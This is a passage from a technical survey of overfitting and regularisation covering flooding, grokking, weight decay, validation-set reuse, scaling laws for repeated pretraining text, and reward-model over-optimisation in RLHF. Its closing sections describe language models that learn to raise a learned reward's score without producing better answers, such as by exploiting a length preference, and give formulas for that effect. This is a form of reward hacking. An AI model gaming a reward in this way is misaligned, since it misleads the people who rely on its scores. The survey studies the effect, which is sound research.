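Plain flooding uses only the average loss. Suppose the floor is 0.10 and two examples have losses of 0.01 and 0.15. Their average is 0.08, so the program raises both losses, even though the network has not learned the second example well enough. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) explains that *iFlood* applies the floor to each example's loss before averaging. With this method, the program raises the loss of 0.01 and lowers the loss of 0.15.

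With cross-entropy, a floor of b on every example discourages the network from giving any label a probability above e^(−b), or about 90% when b is 0.10. That is too low for easy examples, and Bae and colleagues found that iFlood's probabilities were badly calibrated at high confidence.

AdaFlood sets a separate loss floor for each example. It uses an auxiliary network that did not see the example in training, or saw it only before its last layers were reset and retrained. AdaFlood computes the floor from a weighted average of 1 and the probability that this network gives to the example's label. With equal weights, a typical cat image whose label gets a probability of 98% has a floor of 0.01. A wrongly labelled image whose label gets 20% has a floor of 0.51, so training does little to make the main network memorise it.

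AdaFlood raised accuracy by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 over ordinary training, and its advantage over other methods was larger when many labels were wrong. Training its auxiliary network takes extra computation. AdaFlood's floors contain information that the training loss lacks, because they come from predictions on held-out examples.

Holland and Nakatani instead keep one threshold for all examples but replace the sudden reversal with a gradual one, so that examples near the threshold have little influence. After training on CIFAR-10, the gap between test and training cross-entropy was 3.27 with ordinary training, 1.24 with flooding and 1.17 with their method. A floor can shrink this gap just by raising the training loss, but their method also had the lowest test loss on all four image datasets, with similar accuracy. They chose the threshold with validation data,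 as Ishida and colleagues did, and say that how to set it is still an open question.

### Grokking: when stopping comes too soon

All these rules treat a rising validation loss, or a very low training loss, as a sign that further training is useless or harmful. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found cases where this is badly wrong. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. It has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and they trained the network on half of them. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its size.

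The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but its validation accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000, then climbed to nearly 100% by about step one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall, so a patience rule would have stopped training too early unless it allowed for a rise about a thousand times as long as all the training before it.

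This is an extreme form of the double descent over training time in the last section, except that every entry in the table is correct, so the network can fit the training set perfectly and still follow the true rule. Early stopping protects against fitting noise, and this training set had none. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová draw the same distinction between grokking and their own problem, where some labels are unpredictable.

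The delay also depends on the amount of data. In another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed at least 25–30% of the table to generalise. In that range, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% but hardly changed the time to fit the training set. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together.

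### What weight decay does after the training loss reaches zero

Of the training methods Power and colleagues tried, weight decay made the largest difference, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. In most of their experiments, each step shrank every weight by 0.1%, regardless of the training loss. Alone, this would halve the weights about every 690 steps. Minimising the training loss counteracts the shrinkage only for weights the network needs to fit the examples, so weight decay keeps shrinking the rest.

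A linear regression without noise shows how weight decay can improve predictions long after the training loss is close to zero. Suppose that new inputs vary along two directions, each with a variance of 1, but the training inputs vary only along the first, as can happen when there are fewer examples than input variables. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, and their estimates start at 0 and 1. The training set contains no information about the second coefficient, so without weight decay its estimate stays at 1 and the test loss never falls below 1. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01, that estimate shrinks as e^(−0.01t). At t = 5, the training loss is 0.0003 but the test loss is still 0.91, and by t = 300 the test loss has fallen to 0.003. Stopping once the training loss was nearly zero would have missed almost all of the improvement from weight decay.

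Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking in deep networks in a similar way. When they plotted loss against the overall size of the weights, the training curve was typically L-shaped and the test curve U-shaped, so networks with large weights fit the training set well but generalise badly. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training set quickly, but it generalises only after its weights have shrunk to the size where test loss is lowest. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

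In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and several other models. They suggest that it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. They also induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding inputs that carried only spurious information.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to do modular addition by using trigonometric identities. The parts of the network that do this grew gradually while validation accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with those parts.

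Weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues switched it off for the million-step run on division, to show how late generalisation can begin. As in logistic regression, the cross-entropy gradient never quite disappears, and their optimiser, Adam, rescales small gradients so the steps don't shrink with them. One reason networks without regularisation often fail to grok, according to Lucas Prieto and colleagues in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), is that their scores grow until rounding errors wipe out the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy of an example can round to exactly zero once its margin is above about 17. When the researchers prevented these errors, networks generalised without any regularisation.

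Waiting longer can also fail. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even when trained on 95% of the table, the networks only memorised their training examples within the 100,000 steps allowed. Shortly after memorisation, such a run has the same accuracy curves as one that will later generalise. Nanda and colleagues could see the difference earlier, but only because they had already worked out the method the successful network uses.

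### When the validation set becomes a proxy

Choosing a checkpoint, a loss floor or a penalty by its validation score makes that score too optimistic, as with the thousand classifiers. The flooding experiment above compared 51 floors on 100 validation examples, and the chosen floor varied between trials with a standard deviation of up to 0.08.

This bias grows slowly with the number of models if they are all fixed in advance, but it can grow much faster when people use earlier scores to design later models. Suppose that a contest scores yes-or-no predictions on 10,000 hidden examples, and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best of them will score about 51.6%. But the contestant can also reverse every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on these particular examples, and the vote adds up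 these small advantages. Its expected score is

Φ(√(2k/πn))

where k is the number of submissions, n the number of examples and Φ the cumulative bell curve. Here that is about 60%, although the vote is still right only half the time on new examples. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack in their 2015 paper *The Ladder*.

Researchers had reused the same few test sets for years, and many expected to find serious overfitting. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images with a procedure as close as possible to the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If reuse were the cause, the newest models should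 have lost the most, since their designers had the most past scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

Contests on the website Kaggle allow a more direct check. Contestants see their scores on one set of hidden examples throughout the contest, and the organisers score them on another set once, at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

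One reason for the good news is that the test sets are large. For a million models fixed in advance and the 50,000 images that researchers usually use to compare ImageNet models, the bound from the first section, √(ln m / 2n), is only 1.2 percentage points. Contestants also rarely behave like the attacker above. They mostly submit models they have reason to think are better, and the real differences between those models are often larger than the noise.

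Similarity between models also reduces the risk of reusing a test set, as Horia Mania and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, also from 2019. If two models with 75% accuracy made independent mistakes, exactly one of them would be right on 37.5% of the examples. If that figure is only 10%, the chance variation in the gap between their scores is about half as large. A test set that happens to be easy then raises both scores together and has less effect on which model scores higher. Checkpoints from the same run are especially similar, so choosing among hundreds of them is less risky than it sounds.

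### Protecting the validation set

The simplest protection is a third set of examples, the test set, which the engineers use only once, after making all their choices. If they change the model because of the result, they need a new test set.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, a contestant whose first random guess scored 50% would have only about a 3% chance of seeing any change in 1,000 further guesses. Without such changes, the contestant couldn't tell which guesses to include in the majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays close to the true one even after a very large number of submissions. However, contestants can't see real improvements smaller than the margin.

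In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a method for more general questions. An analyst asks for a statistic, such as a model's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values roughly agree, the analyst gets the training value and learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out value with random noise added. Only these noisy answers count against a limited budget, so the analyst can use the held-out set for a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

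These protections fail if people can choose which results to publish. Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two language models' answers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would overstate that version's quality by about two standard errors.

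## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the cross-entropy averaged over tokens, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For a long time, developers of large language models had little need for the stopping rules in the last section because they had enough text to train on it only once.

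### One pass over fresh text

In single-pass training, each batch contains text new to the model, and its loss is computed before the weights are updated on it. The weights therefore do not depend on the batch when its loss is measured, so that loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, as it was for the classifier chosen before seeing any data. The batch gradient is likewise an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, so on average each step follows the slope of the test loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the usual formulas for predicting loss do not distinguish between unique and repeated tokens, which is harmless as long as every token is a fresh sample.

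When a language model trains on the same text a second time, its weights already depend on that text, so its loss on it is lower than on new text from the same source. The gap grows with further passes. Even a single pass repeats some text if the collection contains copies of the same pages, which is one reason developers remove duplicates.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained billion-parameter models with and without weight decay, a form of regularisation. On 96 billion different tokens, weight decay gave no benefit, and the models learned faster without it. On one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss and benchmark scores of ordinary language models. Both experiments used the same total number of training tokens, so the length of training can't explain the difference.

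### Four passes, and a formula that cannot turn upward

Developers now repeat text because the supply is growing too slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) grows fourfold.

To plan large runs, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the standard one in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

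L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text. The next term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the last is the loss added by having too little data.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended this law to repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. In their formula, an effective amount of data replaces D:

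U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, later refitted this formula to Muennighoff's runs and found an R\* of about 24. With that value, four passes are worth 3.8 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 12, and no number of passes is worth more than 25.

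The effective amount of data never falls as R grows, so the formula cannot predict a rising loss. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the loss rise in some runs, but they left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit, as Kim and colleagues point out.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of filtered web text. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum sooner. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of the multi-pass runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. Muennighoff's formula cannot produce this result for any value of R\*.

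### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They kept the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted coefficient. Each repeat thus still teaches the model something, but it also adds a fixed cost, which is larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger collections of text.

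The best number of passes follows from this law. For a given model and text, another pass lowers the data term at a rate of βB·U^(−β)·(1 + R)^(−β−1) and raises the penalty at a rate of P·N/U. The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal:

1 + R = (βB·U^(1−β) / (P·N))^(1/(1+β))

With the usual amount of weight decay, the fitted values are β = 0.43, B = 4,964 and P = 0.023. The table applies them to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens.

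| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 |

The formula puts the best number of passes at 8.4. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a four-coefficient version, in which each repeat does more damage than the one before, and it puts the best number at 7.9. On the runs with repeated text, the simple penalty explains 95% of the variation in loss and the four-coefficient version 99%, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's formula. Both versions also fit Muennighoff's own data better than that formula does.

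However, P must be refitted for each way of training. Switching to a more heavily filtered text collection changed it by only 5%, but it was about an eighth as large on Muennighoff's runs.

Chai and Xiong independently tested the same quantity, using models trained without weight decay. They compared each repeated run with a run on the same amount of fresh text, and found that the extra loss grew almost in proportion to R·N/U, with an exponent of 1.07. This explains why four passes had seemed almost as good as fresh text. Models are commonly trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If these come from four passes, there are five unique tokens per parameter, and R·N/U is 3/5. Chai and Xiong's fit then gives an extra loss of only about 0.01 bits per byte of text. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text for the same number of passes, would have more than ten times as much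 extra loss.

A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text at every budget tested. Beyond that, the best number of passes depended strongly on model size. On a billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a two-billion-parameter model. When larger models had proportionally more unique text, it hardly changed, staying between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text.

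The simple formula overstates this effect of size. It predicts that the best number of passes falls by a factor of seven when the number of parameters increases sixteenfold, but Chai and Xiong measured a factor of about four. Part of the difference arises because their size labels leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which understates the size of small models most.

The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row, the test loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they went through the whole collection each time. The gap between the loss on text already seen and on new text almost disappeared, however, so a small generalisation gap does not prove that a model is good. The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Twelve passes were still better than one on web pages, but clearly worse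 than one on computer code, which is more predictable.

In a different case, developers repeat a small specialist collection inside a much larger mix. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) fits one power law to the training loss, which falls, and another to the gap between training and test loss, which grows. Their sum, the test loss, can fall and then rise, as it can under the law with a penalty.

### Larger models, fewer passes

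Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can use it for more parameters or more passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues calculated the best combination under each of the three laws, using the four-coefficient version of their own law, and then trained the models. The runs within each group in the table used about the same amount of computation.

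| Unique tokens | Law used to choose the settings | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| 250 million | Muennighoff's | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| 250 million | With a penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 500 million | Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 500 million | With a penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

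For 500 million tokens, the simple formula puts the best number of passes at about 5.9 for the 700-million-parameter model, so ten passes were far too many. For the 2.2-billion-parameter model, it gives 2.6. With half the computation, the Chinchilla law had led to a smaller model trained for eight passes, which reached a perplexity of 18.95. Doubling the computation under that law therefore made the result worse.

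Model size and the number of passes changed together in these runs, so the runs don't show how much of the improvement came from repeating less. The results do contradict the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who favoured smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to coefficients in Muennighoff's formula that came from Hoffmann's runs and fit Muennighoff's single-pass runs poorly. With refitted coefficients, the formula also favours larger models.

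Most of the numbers of passes in this section are run lengths to choose before training starts. Engineers usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can therefore be worse than the final model from a shorter run planned to end at that point. Chai and Xiong trained a separate run for each number of passes and warn that comparing intermediate checkpoints can rank the options wrongly. Patience rules have this weakness because they compare only intermediate checkpoints.

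### Weight decay far above the usual 0.1

Each step in training a large network usually shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the step size times a decay strength, commonly 0.1. With the batches that Lovelace and colleagues used, eight passes over 200 million tokens take about 24,000 steps. At their step sizes, a weight that the training loss did not affect would keep about 76% of its size at a decay strength of 0.1, but only 7% at a strength of 1.0.

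They repeated their experiments at four strengths and fitted the law to each.

| Decay strength | Penalty coefficient P | Lowest reachable loss E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the decay strength from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%. If only P changed, the formula would give about 2.3 times as many passes at the fitted β of 0.43, or 2.5 times as many at a β of 0.3. But strong decay also changes B and β. With all the coefficients fitted at a strength of 1.0, the best number of passes in the 250-million-parameter example rises from 8.4 to 15.6, a factor of 1.9. In the four-coefficient version, it rises from 7.9 to 12.8.

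In this example, strong decay barely changes the predicted loss for up to four passes. At 16 passes, the simple law predicts a loss of 3.18 with strong decay and 3.36 with the usual strength.

In the last column of the table, where fresh text is plentiful, strong decay gives a higher loss at every compute budget because it also shrinks weights that the model needs. It helps only when the budget is large relative to the amount of text. With 100 million unique tokens, a decay strength of 1.0 becomes the best of the four at about 10^18 operations, and with 400 million it takes more than ten times as much computation.

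In a test well above that point, on 500 million tokens, the best settings for the usual strength were five billion parameters and two passes, which gave a perplexity of 18.16. With a strength of 1.0, the best settings were 2.5 billion parameters and four passes, which gave a perplexity of 16.63.

Kim and colleagues had already found that the usual weight decay strength of 0.1 is far too low for repeated text. They trained on 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computation. At that strength, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of passes and the step size for each. When they also tuned the decay strength, the best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The two smaller models did best with 16 passes and the two larger ones with 8.

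With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew, approaching an estimated limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues connect this to the theory of ridge regression, in which the right penalty removes the peak of double descent.

### Noise, masking and dropout

In Ni and colleagues' experiment with 96 passes, removing weight decay hardly harmed the diffusion language models. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. The hidden tokens differ each time, so the model seldom gets exactly the same problem twice. From more than 20,000 runs, Ni and colleagues estimated that a diffusion model with a billion parameters could make about 260 passes over a billion tokens before its loss rose. They warn that their fit tends to overestimate this number, but Chai and Xiong measured about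 four passes for ordinary models of that size.

Some of the apparent advantage of diffusion models came from weak regularisation of the ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds at 257 million parameters, on 100 million unique tokens:

| Decay strength | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the ordinary and diffusion models reach about the same loss. The ordinary model's loss is slightly lower, but this does not show that it is better, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the strong decay for ordinary models and reused it for diffusion models.

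Hiding tokens still helps ordinary models a little. Xu and colleagues trained them to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens masked. With strong weight decay already in use, adding the masked copy lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but by only 0.006 for one with 72 million. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times the text. It also takes more computation, because the model processes every passage twice.

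To explain the gain, they analysed a simple model in which one part of each passage identifies it and another part contains patterns that also occur in other passages. The identifying part works like the serial numbers in the section on logistic regression, and masking makes it unreliable. For example, if the program masks 15% of the tokens, about a fifth of ten-token stretches remain intact.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many such changes on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on only 75 million tokens. Without any of these changes, validation loss was lowest at the 16th of 100 passes through the data and then rose. The table shows the lowest loss for several changes, all of which were switched off for testing.

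| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% and predict ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |
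| Replace 15%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.879 | 292 |

Random replacement worked better than masking at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a mask shows the model where a token is missing, whereas the model has to work out from the context that a random token is wrong. Some changes interfered with each other. Predicting several tokens ahead depends on the nearby text, and replacing 15% of the tokens damages too much of that text. Changes that moved too far from the real task also failed. When Chen and colleagues chose the prediction distance uniformly from one to five tokens ahead, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than with no change.

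They used a decay strength of 0.033, a third of the usual value, so stronger decay might have produced part of these gains. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that noise would still help with stronger decay, but probably by much less than the 0.21 in this table.

Dropout adds noise inside the network instead of to the text. During training, the program switches off each unit with probability p and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average signal the same. The network therefore cannot rely on any particular combination of units to recall a passage. After training, all units are active.

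Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over three billion tokens. These are their average scores on six language benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, decay strength 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion model | 48.1% |
| Ordinary model, decay strength 0.5 | 50.0% |
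| Ordinary model, dropout of 10% | 51.3% |

The program applied this dropout in the layers that process each token separately. A rate of 50% was too high. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, 10% dropout stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores. As with image classifiers, accuracy did not fall as soon as the loss rose. In the ordinary model, validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes, but benchmark scores did not begin to fall until about pass 84.

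Noise, like weight decay, makes the model worse when the text is repeated only a few times. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how they split words into tokens, so that a repeated passage looked different each time. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after 4 passes and lowered it by 0.154 after 16.

### Averaging several models

Another way to use extra computation is to train several models separately on the same text and average their scores for each possible next token. Kim and colleagues found that three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss together than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that adding more models of this size would bring the loss down towards 3.34. That estimated limit fell to 3.27 when they trained each model for more passes with less weight decay, although those settings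 made each model worse on its own.

Yang and colleagues explain why overfitting does less harm in a group. For squared error, the average of K models has an expected loss of

shared error + (individual error − shared error) / K

The individual error is the expected squared error of one model, and the shared error is the expected product of two models' errors on the same example. In a solvable linear model with as many parameters as examples and no noise in the answers, the individual error keeps growing late in training while the shared error stays bounded. Averaging the models therefore suppresses the growing contribution from individual error.

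How much longer to train an averaged group of K models than a single model depends on where the signal lies. For a large group, the best stopping time grows in proportion to K if the signal is concentrated in the strong directions of the data. It grows as K^(2/3) if the true coefficients are equal in all directions, and levels off if they are larger in the weak directions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with language models, averaging also delayed the best stopping point. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model of twice the width that used the same amount of computation.

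### Stopping sooner or training longer

Using computation for a larger model rather than more passes shortens training, as in the runs with three passes instead of ten. This needs no more regularisation than usual, but the larger model takes more computation to run afterwards. Strong weight decay, noise, dropout and averaging instead make longer training useful. Averaging also increases the computation needed to use the result, but Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's advantage.

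A later turning point does not always mean a lower minimum loss. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the combination with 15% random tokens improved until pass 292, but its lowest loss was higher than the one the combination with 5% reached in 68 passes. The heavier noise slowed useful learning as well as memorisation.

These limits on repetition apply only to pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a later stage, in which developers train an existing model on long worked solutions to problems. For the same number of training steps, many passes over a few examples could work better than a single pass over a larger set. In one seven-billion-parameter model, repeating 200 examples also damaged its general knowledge less than a single pass over a larger set did.

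## Reward models learned from a limited number of comparisons

In all the cases so far, each training example came with a right answer. Many requests to a language model, such as those for a summary or advice, have no single right answer. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives any answer a score, and developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

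Training a language model with a learned reward model relies on two proxies, the second built on the first. The reward model's training loss covers only a finite set of comparisons, and its score then stands in for people's judgement while the language model trains.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' scores. The larger the difference, the higher the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training lowers the log loss on the choices people made, so a reward model can overfit like any other classifier. If people happened to prefer the longer answer in most of a small sample of comparisons, the model may score long answers too highly.

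Training a language model against the reward model can cause a different problem, over-optimisation, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes from overfitting. In overfitting, the training and test losses measure the same task on different examples. In over-optimisation, the language model does get better at earning a high score, but higher scores no longer mean better answers. Testing on new prompts therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers, because those scores are high too.

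An overfitted reward model is one cause of over-optimisation. In a 2022 test described by Lambert, Yuntao Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first reward model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This test detects errors caused by chance features of one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share.

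### Best-of-n and the KL budget

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. The larger n is, the harder the program searches for a high score.

KL divergence measures how far this moves the system from its original behaviour. It is the average, over the answers the new system gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If a system gave only the top-scoring 1% of its former answers, each would be 100 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. In best-of-n, an answer that beats a fraction u of all answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

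KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If several answers can tie, the true figure is lower.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often maximise

average score − β · KL

where KL is measured from the model at the start of this training. The penalty works like weight decay that pulls towards the starting model instead of towards zero. Alternatively, they can set a KL budget K and stop when training has used it up. Either way, they stop short of the highest score that the language model could reach.

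Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the answers were equally good whatever the penalty's weight, β, and a larger β only made training settle sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need different KL budgets. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, and over-optimisation also began at a larger divergence.

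### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges takes a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held out a tenth of these. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels and optimised a language model against them.

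With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength). In the best-of-n formula, the gain is at first proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, or 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

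Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that each score is the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise. The expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of every increase in the score,

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

so selection disappoints, as in the optimiser's curse, but never does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data. A reward model that has learned this pattern keeps raising the score for length, even where extra length no longer improves the answer. Noise with heavier tails than a bell curve is another possible cause, which the next section takes up.

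More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the later fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. But Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data.

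### A law for data and budget together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The original language model picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained one can also use M comparisons, whose pairs were chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt. If its KL divergence from the original is at most K, its average gain over μ is at most

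σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. The proof bounds the gain once for each.

The first half uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new system is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Take f to be t times the reward's excess over μ, for some positive number t. Under the old system the rewards follow the bell curve, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

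t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives a bound of K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. Its minimum value, σ√(2K), matches the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

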